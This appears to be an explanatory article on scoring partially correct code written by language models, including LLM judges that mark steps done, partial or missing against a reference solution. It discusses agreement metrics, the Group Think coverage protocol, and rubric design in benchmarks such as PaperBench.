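# Grading generated code step by step against a reference solution with an LLM judge

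## Why partial progress in code is hard to measure

The usual way to score a program written by a language model is to run it against tests. This gives only a pass or a fail, even though a program with several parts can be half right. Step-by-step grading instead divides the programming task into parts. A second language model compares the program with a correct solution and records whether each part is done, partly done or missing. The score is the share of parts done.

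*Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025), a MediaTek Research paper about one model reasoning in several parallel threads, includes a small programming task that illustrates the difficulty. The program receives a list of students with their test scores and has to average each student's scores, assign a letter grade, format a line of text per student, join the lines into a report, and print the report. One of the four students in the sample data, Diana, has an empty list of scores.

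Suppose a model writes five functions for this task and four are correct. The fifth computes an average by dividing the sum of the scores by their count. It correctly returns 86.33 for Alice, but Diana has no scores, so it divides by zero and Python stops with an error before printing anything. A test that checks the printed report would fail both this program and an empty file, so both score zero. Yet a programmer could fix the program with one line, whereas starting from the empty file would mean writing all of the code.

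### Tests and the all-or-nothing rule

A unit test is a small program that runs the candidate on a fixed input and checks the result. One test for the student task might call the grading function with 86.33 and check that it returns a B. A test suite is the set of all such tests for a task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made running test suites the standard way to score code models with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A problem counts as solved only if a generated function passes all its tests.

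The score that goes with this rule is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, researchers generate n programs, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k programs contains no correct one. If one of five programs is correct, pass@1 is 0.2. Six of the ten ways to pick two programs leave out the correct one, so pass@2 is 0.4. The benchmark score is the average over problems. The measure is still in use. For example, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with about 764 extra tests per problem.

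Chen and colleagues counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They argued that developers judge code the same way, since a team usually accepts new code only once it passes its tests. They also considered and rejected a softer score, the percentage of tests passed. The paper that introduced APPS, a collection of contest-style problems, had reported that score alongside the percentage of problems solved, because so few programs were fully correct that the stricter score was noisy.

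The share of tests passed doesn't measure how much of the task is done. Suppose a program that processes student scores has four correct functions but fails whenever a student has no scores. It passes no tests if every test includes such a student, and nine in ten if only one in ten does. The same program's pass rate therefore depends on which inputs the test writer chose.

However, Le, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, object that the strict rule gives a solution that fails one edge case the same verdict as one that fails every test. They point out that raising k doesn't help much, because each of the k attempts still gets an all-or-nothing verdict.

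Such near misses occur in practice. In *IDE-Bench*, Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five attempts each at 80 tasks in unpublished code repositories. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts, consistent with 11 of 12 tests, but scored 0% on pass@5. GPT-5.2 passed every test and scored 100%. Mateega and colleagues think the three models had the core logic right and most likely failed on output format or an edge case. They also warn that the last 8.3% can take a disproportionate amount of work, so the share of tests passed is not a reliable measure of the share of work done.

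Under the all-or-nothing rule, the share of programs that pass falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On a five-step task, about 59% of its programs (0.9⁵) are fully correct. Another 33% have exactly one wrong step, and these make up about four out of five failures. On a twenty-step task, only about 12% of its programs are fully correct, although the model still gets 90% of the steps right.

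Real steps aren't independent. A model that misreads the task tends to get several steps wrong together, so errors compound less than the formula implies. But Chen and colleagues did observe compounding when they built problems by chaining simple string operations from a set of 13, such as converting text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the pass rate of Codex, their 2021 model, by a factor of two to three, as one would expect if Codex got each added operation right between a third and a half of the time.

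### Text similarity, an earlier graded score

Before pass@k, researchers graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, a program accepted as correct for the task. They usually used BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short runs of consecutive words the candidate shares with the reference and penalizes candidates that are too short. BLEU took little compute, needed no test suite, and gave a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

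Code has structure that BLEU ignores, so *CodeBLEU* (2020) proposed a weighted average of four comparisons: plain word overlap, word overlap with extra weight on the language's keywords, overlap in grammatical structure, and overlap in how values flow from one variable to another. On three tasks, this average correlated with human scores at 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.92 to 0.97 for BLEU.

Despite those high correlations, the method fails on a basic case, correct code written differently from the reference. In *CODEJUDGE*, Tong and Zhang (2024) show this by scoring four candidates against one reference solution for a function that should sort the letters inside each word of a sentence.

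| Candidate | pass@1 | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call missing, crashes on every input | 0 | 0.779 | 0.852 |
| Empty function | 0 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| Correct, one variable renamed | 1 | 0.858 | 0.983 |
| Correct, written as an explicit loop | 1 | 0.231 | 0.851 |

BLEU scores the crashing program far above the correct loop, and CodeBLEU scores them equally. The tests pass both correct programs but don't measure partial progress, so the candidate that lacks one call gets the same score as the empty function.

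Larger comparisons had similar results. Chen and colleagues found that the distributions of BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect HumanEval programs overlapped heavily. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) compared six similarity metrics with software developers' ratings of how useful generated snippets were. On Python one-liners, none of the metrics reliably predicted which of two models the developers would rate higher when the models' scores differed by less than five points out of 100. Papers at the time were claiming progress based on smaller gaps.

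### A language model as the judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates another model's output. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of such judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code. It defines the judge as a model that receives the item to evaluate, the criteria and optionally a reference, and returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with an explanation. Early support for LLM judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. But finding a bug is a different task from choosing between chat answers, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the early studies also found systematic biases and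 left open whether smaller models judge equally well.

An LLM judge needs no test suite, can read a program too unfinished to run, and can in principle recognize a loop as equivalent to a one-line expression. On the letter-sorting example, Tong and Zhang had their judge look for specific kinds of error and deducted points by severity. The crashing candidate got 0.50, the empty one 0, and both correct ones 1.00, which is about what a teacher would give. ICE-Score, an older LLM judge that gives a single overall rating from 0 to 4, gave both the crashing program and the correct loop a 3, even when it was shown the reference solution. Asking the judge a narrower question therefore seems to help.

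Step-by-step grading uses the reference solution differently from BLEU. The judge treats it as a standard for what each part of the program should accomplish, and the candidate may accomplish it in a different way. The reference can also fill gaps in the task description. For example, the student task does not specify what Diana's average should be, and a reference solution that returns 0 for an empty list gives the judge something definite to check against. He et al. treat the reference as optional, and many judges work without one.

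The judge then marks each step as done if the candidate implements it correctly, partial if the candidate covers only some of it, and missing if no code for it appears. The crashing student program would plausibly get four steps marked done and one marked partial, for the averaging function that works for everyone except Diana. An empty file would get all five marked missing. The coverage score is the share of steps credited to the candidate, from 0 to 1. If a partial mark earns nothing, the two programs score 0.8 and 0. In Hsu and colleagues' protocol, the judge writes its marks into a copy of the candidate's code.

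### Measures of agreement

Such marks are trustworthy only to the extent that they match a more reliable source, such as executed tests or expert graders. Researchers report this match using several different measures, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

Suppose a judge grades 100 steps, 80 of which are correct, and a mark of "partial" counts as "not done". The judge marks 76 of the correct steps as done, and the other 4 are missed credit. It also marks 8 of the 20 wrong steps as done, which is false credit, and rejects the other 12.

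| Measure | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all marks that are right | (76 + 12) / 100 = 0.88 |
| Precision | Share of the steps marked done that are correct | 76 / 84 = 0.90 |
| Recall | Share of the correct steps that the judge marked done | 76 / 80 = 0.95 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59 |
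| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus observed disagreement over chance disagreement | Two graders match on 6 of 10 yes-or-no items: 0.095 |
| Rank correlation | How far two scores put programs in the same order | Four programs, one neighbouring pair swapped: 0.67 (Kendall) or 0.80 (Spearman) |
| AUROC | Chance that a random correct program outscores a random wrong one | Correct: 0.9 and 0.6; wrong: 0.7 and 0.2; three of four pairs in order: 0.75 |

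The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the steps are correct. A judge that marked all 100 steps as done without reading them would have an accuracy of 0.80, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.89, but a kappa of 0. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give a more extreme case: if 95% of items belong to one category and two people assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of the items. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In the table, the expected agreement is 0.704, because the judge marks 84% of steps done and 80% are correct (0.84 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.20).

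Alpha rests on the same idea but also works with any number of graders and with missing data. It can weight disagreements by size, which suits ordered marks because confusing done with missing can then count as a larger disagreement than confusing done with partial. In the table's example, from Krippendorff's *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), 60% raw agreement is barely better than chance. Neither coefficient measures whether the marks are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers who share a prejudice can agree and both be wrong.

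Rank correlation and AUROC apply when the judge gives a score rather than a yes or no. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of program pairs that the two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's correlates the rank positions. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither depends on the level of the scores, so a judge that scores every program's coverage 0.2 too high has a perfect rank correlation even though every score is wrong. AUROC doesn't depend on the level either. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that scores every correct program above every wrong one, even if the correct ones get 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.2.

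## How a judge marks each step as done, partial or missing

Hsu and colleagues wanted to know how fast a program takes shape, so they needed more than a single verdict on the finished program. In Group Think, each of the model's parallel threads of reasoning (a "thinker") can see everything the others have written so far, down to the last token (a word or a piece of a word). If one thinker is already working on a function, another can move on to a different one. Hsu and colleagues measured progress by completion coverage, the share of the task finished after each thinker has written a given number of tokens.

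They tried this on three kinds of task, two of which have finished work that is easy to count. One is to list 100 boys' names. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, collects the names into a list, and a script divides the number of distinct names by 100. The other is to fill in a table of shortest paths between the five nodes of a graph, and a script counts the entries.

A half-written program has no such entries. An averaging function can appear in the middle of a paragraph of planning, under any name, so a script would have trouble finding it, let alone checking it. For programming, Hsu and colleagues therefore had a language model decide which parts were correct.

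### From problem to marked copy

Hsu and colleagues also used a language model to write the problems. They asked GPT-4o for a multi-step programming problem that requires several Python functions, with the full specification and a complete, correct implementation, and then extracted the numbered steps from that implementation. The reference solution therefore has some code for every step, but the steps follow the way GPT-4o happened to split up its own program. The researchers aimed for problems that a single chain of reasoning can solve within 5,000 tokens, but do not state how many they used.

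Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, writes the candidate. It is given the problem but not the solution. It is told that several thinkers share the task, that they can solve it together even if each has only part of the answer, and that they should not repeat one another. The result mixes plans, explanations and pieces of code, and often isn't a file that Python could run.

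GPT-4.1 then acts as the judge. It receives the problem, the reference solution and the candidate. It must identify which step each piece of code covers and compare that code with the reference. It copies out the whole candidate, inserting a DONE token with the step's number after the code for each finished step. If the code covers only part of a step, it inserts a PARTIAL token instead. It returns the marked copy as one field of a JSON object, which a script can read.

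There is no token for a missing step. If no token in the copy has the number 5, step 5 is missing.

The description of the program's input and output does not count as a step. Hsu and colleagues print the opening of a run in which five thinkers work on the student report, and the first thinker spends it on a function that looks through the student records and prints a warning for any student without a "scores" entry. That is reasonable code, but it belongs to none of the five numbered steps and earns nothing. (It would not have caught Diana either, whose entry exists but is empty.)

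One piece of code can receive several tokens. For example, if a candidate joins the lines of the report and prints them in a single statement, the judge inserts the tokens for steps 4 and 5 one after the other. Without this rule, a candidate would lose credit just for dividing the program differently from GPT-4o.

The prompt has no rule for the opposite case, where several pieces of code cover the same step. This happens in the printed run, where the third thinker writes that the fourth has already started on the averages, but then produces nearly the same averaging function. Presumably the judge marks both functions and the script counts step 1 once, since otherwise coverage could exceed 1.

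### What the position of a mark adds

The position of each DONE token in the text also shows how much the model had generated when it finished that step. Suppose a single thinker's copy has DONE tokens for steps 2, 1, 3 and 4 after 150, 400, 520 and 900 tokens, and none for step 5. Its coverage is 0.2 after 150 tokens, 0.4 after 400, 0.6 after 520 and 0.8 from 900 onwards. The judge therefore produces a full curve of coverage against length from one reading of the candidate. A judge that only returned a list of verdicts would have to grade the candidate again at each length.

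With several thinkers writing at the same time, Hsu and colleagues count tokens separately for each one, because the user's wait depends largely on the longest thread. A step is done as soon as any thinker finishes it. In the printed run, the fourth thinker completes its averaging function within its first 100 tokens and the third within its first 120, so step 1 is done by token 100 and the third thinker's copy doesn't change that.

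The resulting curves show that a single chain of reasoning levelled off far from full coverage, while groups of four or more thinkers came close to a complete solution. Threads that had no access to one another's output did about as well as Group Think at short lengths, but fell further behind as they got longer or more numerous because they increasingly repeated each other's work.

These curves measure how many correct parts exist somewhere in the group's reasoning, which is narrower than progress towards a working program. In the printed run, the second and fifth thinkers both build on a data structure called "student_results", which no thinker has created yet. Five threads could contain five correct functions that do not fit together, and coverage would still be 1.

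The curves also cannot go down. If a thinker writes a correct averaging function and breaks it in a later rewrite, a DONE token placed after the first version still counts. The judge sees the whole text and might withhold that token, but the prompt has no rule for revisions.

### Marking the student report

The candidate below attempts the five steps of the student report. It makes the mistake with Diana's empty list and never prints anything. The comments show where the judge's tokens would go.

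```python
def average(scores):
    return round(sum(scores) / len(scores), 2)
# PARTIAL, step 1

def letter(avg):
    if avg >= 90: return "A"
    if avg >= 80: return "B"
    if avg >= 70: return "C"
    if avg >= 60: return "D"
    return "F"
# DONE, step 2

def line(name, avg):
    return f"{name}: Average = {avg}, Grade = {letter(avg)}"
# DONE, step 3

def report(students):
    return "\n".join(line(s["name"], average(s["scores"]))
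                     for s in students)
# DONE, step 4

result = report(students_data)
```

A careful judge would give these marks, assuming the reference solution handles an empty list. They agree well with the results of running each part separately.

| Step | Mark | Result of running the part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average | Partial | 86.33, 90.33 and 69.0 for Alice, Bob and Charlie; division by zero for Diana |
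| 2. Letter grade | Done | B, A and D for those three averages |
| 3. Format | Done | "Alice: Average = 86.33, Grade = B" |
| 4. Combine | Done | Three correct lines without Diana; an error with her |
| 5. Print | Missing | No code to run |

The mark for step 4 is debatable. The function that combines the lines stops with an error on the sample data, but only because it calls the averaging function. The judge's instructions are to determine whether each function is correct, which favours marking down only step 1. A judge that traces the whole program could reasonably mark step 4 as partial too.

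The program fails any test that runs it as a whole and checks the printed report. If a programmer makes the averaging function return 0 for an empty list, the program runs to the end but prints nothing, so it still fails. If the programmer adds only a print statement instead, the program crashes before reaching it. The program scores zero on an output test until both repairs are made, while the number of steps marked done rises by one with each repair, from three to five.

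Running the program on the sample data exposes the problem with Diana's empty list every time, while the judge finds it only if it checks the empty-list case when reading a line of code that looks normal.

### Partial marks and wrong code

Hsu and colleagues define coverage by the number of correct parts, but the judge produces DONE and PARTIAL tokens, and they don't state what a PARTIAL token contributes in the main text or the appendix. Presumably it contributes nothing, since a partly covered step isn't a correct part. The student candidate then scores 3/5, or 0.6. If a partial mark earned half a point, for example, the candidate would score 0.7. The curve for a model that leaves many functions half finished would also level off higher if partial marks counted.

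Code that covers a whole step but gets it wrong exposes a more serious gap. Suppose the grading function tests for an average above 90 instead of 90 or more, so an average of exactly 90 gets a B. PARTIAL is meant for code that covers only part of a step, and this function covers all of it. The judge must compare each function with the reference, which is a reason not to output DONE. But a later instruction is to output a DONE token after the implementation of each step, with no mention of correctness. A judge could defend inserting DONE, PARTIAL or nothing.

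If a partial mark earns no credit, PARTIAL and no token lead to the same score. The main concern is then how often the judge follows the later instruction literally and marks wrong code as DONE.

### Errors in copying

The judge has to reproduce the text it marks, so most of its output is copied. If four thinkers have written 1,000 tokens each, it has to repeat all 4,000 to add perhaps five of its own.

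*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compared three ways to mark passages in a text: copying out the text with tags around the passages, quoting them, and giving their character positions. The four tasks included finding names and grammatical errors. Copying with tags gave the most consistent results. Character positions did badly throughout, because language models are poor at counting characters. On grammatical errors, Google's Gemma 4 31B reached an F1 of 52.9% with tags and 9.4% with positions. Quoting used fewer tokens than copying and was often competitive, but when the same words occurred several times in the text, the model also had to give the number of the occurrence. Code often repeats the same text, which is a reason to prefer copying when grading it.

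Models tend to correct what they copy. Semin and colleagues list typos, capital letters and even false statements among the things models have been known to "fix". In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 70B had to quote the town name "Saint - Gaudens", written with spaces around the hyphen, and returned "Saint-Gaudens".

With code, a correction can change the mark. Suppose the judge has just read a reference solution that returns 0 for an empty list, and it adds that line while copying the candidate's averaging function. The copied function is now correct, so the judge inserts DONE after it and gives the candidate credit for a line the judge wrote.

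The closest evidence from code on how often that would happen concerns repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 correct Python functions and asked models to fix them. The minimal fix never touched more than two lines, but many models rewrote far more. For a single off-by-one error, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Of 530 repairs that passed the tests but changed much more than necessary, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks. A missing guard against an empty list, the defect in the student candidate, was among the bugs most associated with such rewriting.

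A judge isn't asked to fix anything, so it should alter much less of the code, and its instructions should reduce changes further. When Zhu and colleagues asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average amount of unnecessary change fell by about a third. In their prompt, Hsu and colleagues require a complete copy of the code and forbid removing any part of it, but they don't explicitly forbid additions.

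*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) is another rough guide. It tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, including coding. Even the frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions. That would be about 1.4% per interaction if spread evenly, but the actual errors were sparse and severe. A judge makes one pass over a fairly short text and doesn't edit it, so altered code is probably uncommon. But the marked copy gets longer with each extra thinker, so any errors will occur mostly in the larger groups.

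Omissions also matter because they shift the curve. If the judge skips 50 tokens of planning before a function, the function appears complete 50 tokens too early.

A script can detect both kinds of damage by deleting the inserted tokens from the copy and comparing what remains with the original. The comparison must allow for JSON escaping, which requires the judge to put a backslash before every quotation mark and double every backslash already in the code. The expression that joins the report's lines contains both characters. Hsu and colleagues do not report making such a comparison.

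The format also prevents the judge from reasoning before it gives a verdict. Everything it writes is part of the copy, so it has to choose between DONE and PARTIAL as soon as it has copied the function. Semin and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned spontaneously before answering when no fixed format prevented it, and that this could improve the answer. The marked copy also contains no explanations, so a person who disagrees with a PARTIAL token can't see why the judge chose it. Other prompt designs have the judge write an explanation before its verdict.

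### Errors and gaps in the reference solution

The mark for Diana's average depends on a reference solution that GPT-4o generated in the same response as the problem. Hsu and colleagues call these solutions correct but do not report running them.

GPT-4o was a good but imperfect programmer. In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (2024), 87.6% of its solutions passed the automatic checks on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. It probably fails less often on tasks like the student report, which is easier than many LeetCode exercises and has no time limit.

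Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, used GPT-4o more like the Group Think evaluation did. The model wrote new Python problems with solutions and tests. They ran each solution on its tests, gave the model the results so that it could revise, and discarded the problems that still failed. In one set of 1,002 problems, about half were discarded, though some of these may have had correct solutions and faulty tests. When they checked 100 of the remaining problems from each set by hand, 96% to 98% were fully correct. Running the code therefore doesn't catch every error, but it takes little compute, and skipping it means trusting the model's first attempt.

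For simple tasks, a wrong reference is probably less common than an unspecified edge case. Garg and colleagues found that the generated problems sometimes had no rule for empty arrays, so a programmer could not know whether to return None or −1. After they had the model add the missing rules, the accuracy of most tested models rose by 5% to 15%, evidently because some of the answers previously marked as failures had been reasonable guesses.

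The student task also does not specify Diana's average, and Hsu and colleagues do not print the reference solution. If the reference returns 0 for an empty list, as two thinkers in the printed run do, the partial mark for the crashing function is correct. If the reference divides by the number of scores, it crashes too, just as the candidate's function does. A judge that follows the reference would then mark the function done, which is false credit. A candidate that reports "no scores" for Diana breaks no rule in the problem, but a judge whose reference returns 0 may mark it partial, which is missed credit.

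Some evidence suggests that judges wrongly reject answers more often than they wrongly accept them, though it comes from grading answers to factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Most of the wrongful rejections occurred where the references were incomplete. The balance may differ for code, since a function can look just like the reference and still contain a bug, but in both settings a judge might plausibly penalize harmless differences from the reference.

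A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked models to grade by the reference they were given (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026). With random false references for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges were especially prone to rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

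A judge's tendency to rely on its own knowledge over the reference could occasionally help when grading code, because a judge that recognizes an error in the reference may still give credit to a correct function. But the reference is then no longer the standard, and two judges with the same prompt and reference can grade by different standards.

### No check of the marks

Hsu and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4.1's marks with executed tests or with human graders' marks. The error bars on their curves show the standard deviation across repeated runs, so they would not reveal a judge that makes the same mistake in every run.

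The main conclusion compares methods that were all graded by GPT-4.1. If its scores were too high by the same amount for every method, Group Think would still score higher than the others. The claim that four or more thinkers get close to a full solution is more sensitive to such an error, because it depends on how high the scores are and not only on their order.

The error probably also differs between methods. A step counts as done if any thinker earns a DONE token for it, so each additional attempt is another chance of false credit. Suppose the judge gives DONE to a wrong function 10% of the time and its errors are independent. A step with four wrong attempts in four threads then has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of false credit, compared with 10% for a step with one wrong attempt.

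That favours several threads over a single chain, and it favours independent threads most, since they attempt the same steps repeatedly. So Group Think's lead over a single chain may be smaller than the curves suggest, and its lead over independent threads may be larger. One could check this by running a sample of the functions marked done and counting how many fail.

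## How a task is divided into steps that can be graded

Someone has to define the steps before a judge can grade them. The student report has five steps because GPT-4o's program happened to have five parts. Another programmer might have used three functions, or added a separate one for students without scores, and the same candidate would have received a different coverage score. Whoever writes the list has to choose how small the steps are, whether they may overlap, and whether credit for one depends on another.

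### Splitting one step into three

The student candidate scores 0.6 if partial marks count as zero. Its averaging step gets a partial mark because of Diana's empty list. The table shows two reasonable ways to split that step into three, and the marks the same code would get under each.

| Averaging step | Marks | Score of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Partial | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Compute the average; round it; return 0 for an empty list | Done, done, missing | 5/7 = 0.71 |
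| Compute and round the average; do not crash on an empty list; return 0 for an empty list | Done, missing, missing | 4/7 = 0.57 |

Splitting the averaging function gives credit for the parts that work, but it also raises the function's share of the total score from one fifth to three sevenths. Splitting the letter-grade function, which has no errors, into three steps would also raise the candidate's score to 5/7, only because that function would count for more. Weighting the three smaller steps so that together they count for one fifth of the score, as the original step did, fixes this. The candidate then gets 0.73 or 0.67, depending on how the averaging function is split, and splitting the letter-grade function doesn't change the score.

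The last row of the table also contains an overlap. A function that crashes on an empty list can't return 0 for it, so the candidate loses credit for two steps because of one missing line. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) lists this double penalty among the main ways rubrics fail, and it limits each of its own criteria to one aspect of an answer.

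Overlap between criteria is hard to remove once they are written. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reports that models sometimes write the same criterion twice, word for word. A script can delete these copies, but near-duplicates are harder to remove. *Rubricon* (2026) describes asking language models several times which criteria were redundant. Deleting every criterion that any call flagged would have removed distinct checks, while deleting only those that all calls flagged left duplicates in place. *Many Voices, One Reward* keeps near-duplicates on purpose, on the grounds that a requirement mentioned by several differently prompted models is probably important. That may be true, but an explicit weight would have the same effect and be easier to check.

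The clearest evidence of how much splitting matters comes from medicine. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied benchmarks in which a model grades chatbot answers against criteria written by clinicians. Some criteria bundle several items under "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". They rewrote each bundle of N items as N criteria, each worth an equal share of the original points, and had the same model grade the same answers again. On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the conversations that contained them, because answers now got credit for the items they did include. Splitting the "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. Over the whole benchmark, scores shifted by only a few points, and the six models they compared stayed in the same order.

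Most bundled steps in code are of the "all of" kind. For example, an averaging function has to handle both full and empty lists. Dividing steps more finely should therefore mostly raise the scores of half-right programs. The "at least one of" kind applies where the task allows alternatives, such as sorting with a library call or with a loop. These steps should not be split, because a sensible program uses only one of the alternatives.

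Small steps probably make marking more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pairs of judge models reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 over 1,306 marks. *SWE Atlas* attributes this agreement to criteria that each cover one thing and make sense on their own. Models agree much less about what counts as one thing. When Dixit and Hosseini asked five models which HealthBench Professional criteria combined several things, the share flagged ranged from 11.4% to 29.6% across models. The models' average kappa on which criteria had a given type of defect was only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect, while the same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 on whether answers met the criteria. Judges can therefore mark a list of steps consistently even if another writer would have divided the task differently.

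### PaperBench's trees of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, has the most developed set of graded steps. It asks AI agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. Each agent must write the software without using the original code and supply a script that runs all the experiments.

The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top level is a single requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level lists the individual contributions, the one below that lists the parts of each contribution, and so on down to the leaves, which are the requirements the judge marks. In the tree for a paper on reinforcement learning, one branch runs from implementing the methods, through the model's architecture and its encoder, to a leaf that requires the encoder to rescale a reward to between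 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins.

Starace and colleagues kept dividing the requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves. Each leaf is graded pass or fail, and a half-finished component earns partial credit by passing some of its leaves. The score of every higher node is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. The researchers set the weights by hand according to how important each requirement is to the paper, which may differ from how hard it is to implement.

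The 15-minute rule limits the size of a leaf but not the number of leaves. The smallest tree has 69 leaves and the largest has 1,963, of which 1,815 check only that a particular run took place. The paper with the largest tree accounts for almost a quarter of all the leaves, but it has no extra influence on the benchmark score because the 20 papers' scores count equally.

Each paper's tree took several weeks to write. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then corrected it under a formal agreement. The team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The authors also settled points that their papers left open, and the agents received these clarifications with the paper. The student report lacks this kind of information, since nobody specified Diana's average.

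PaperBench needed this effort partly because it had no reliable reference solutions. Starace and colleagues found that the original authors' code was often incomplete or buggy, so a judge could not just compare a candidate with it. They also expect that more reliable judges will be able to grade larger steps. By that reasoning, the right step size for GPT-4.1 in the Group Think evaluation may be too small for a newer judge.

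### Credit for code that may not run

Before grading, the researchers run the agent's script on a fresh virtual machine. The judge then grades three types of leaf and receives different files for each type.

| Type of leaf | What earns a pass | What the judge sees | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to implement the requirement correctly | Documentation, source code, the script | 3,674 |
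| Execution | A particular experiment ran | The same files and the log of the run | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output supports a finding of the paper | Documentation, the script, the log and output files, but no source code | 566 |

For example, in the tree for a paper about predicting what a model will forget, a code leaf requires code that generates and grades a model's predictions on a test set. An execution leaf requires that the evaluation of one forecasting method ran in every configuration and recorded its scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show that the method performs worse without one of its components.

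Starace and colleagues kept all three types of leaf rather than grading only results or only code. Matching the results is what replication means, but with result leaves alone, an agent that wrote most of the code correctly and made one mistake in running it would get nothing. They give credit for unexecuted code so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. They also considered using only code leaves, which would be enough in theory because truly correct code runs and produces the right results, but in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

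PaperBench also has a code-only variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, meant to avoid the need for expensive hardware and cut the cost of grading a submission from about $66 to $10. For OpenAI's o1, the Pearson correlation between scores on the variant and scores on the full benchmark was only 0.48, which means the code-only scores account for about 23% of the variation in full scores. Some of that correlation is built in, since the full benchmark includes the code leaves. With the same setup, o1 averaged 43.4% on the variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

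All the marks in the Group Think evaluation are code-only. The gap should be smaller there, because a five-line function has less room for hidden faults than a machine-learning experiment. PaperBench's correlation also mixes two causes with different implications for a judge. Some code looked right but was wrong, so it didn't deserve credit. Other code may have been correct and deserved credit, but the agent never ran it or the run failed elsewhere in the script.

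### How one error can count several times

In PaperBench, a submission without a working script automatically fails every execution leaf and result leaf, which in the largest tree means 1,837 of the 1,963 leaves. Each tree lists requirements roughly in order of dependency, but it doesn't record exactly which ones a given leaf needs. Starace and colleagues suggest improving this with a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each requirement to those that rely on it.

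The student report shows how much the treatment of dependence matters. If a programmer adds the missing print statement to the candidate, only the empty-list error remains, and the score then depends on the rule for later steps.

| Rule | Steps credited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by its own code | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.8 |
| Run each part and require it to work for all four students | 2 and 3 | 0.4 |
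| Credit a step only if all the steps before it have credit | None | 0 |

Under the middle rule, combining and printing also fail because both need the averages. The letter-grade and formatting functions still pass because they work when given the averages, but under the strictest rule they get no credit either. The candidate has only one faulty line, and fixing it would raise the score to 1 under any of the three rules.

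Real benchmarks show similar effects. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote 365 requirements for 55 AI development tasks and recorded which requirements depend on which. Three human experts then agreed on marks for three coding agents. The table gives the share of requirements each agent met, both overall and counting only those whose prerequisites it also met.

| Agent | Each requirement on its own | Prerequisites also met |
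|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.80% | 28.96% |
| OpenHands | 42.89% | 28.68% |
| MetaGPT | 22.13% | 6.55% |

The agents rank in the same order when a requirement counts only if its prerequisites are also met, but the relative gaps between them change. GPT-Pilot met about twice as many requirements as MetaGPT when each counted separately, and more than four times as many when prerequisites were included.

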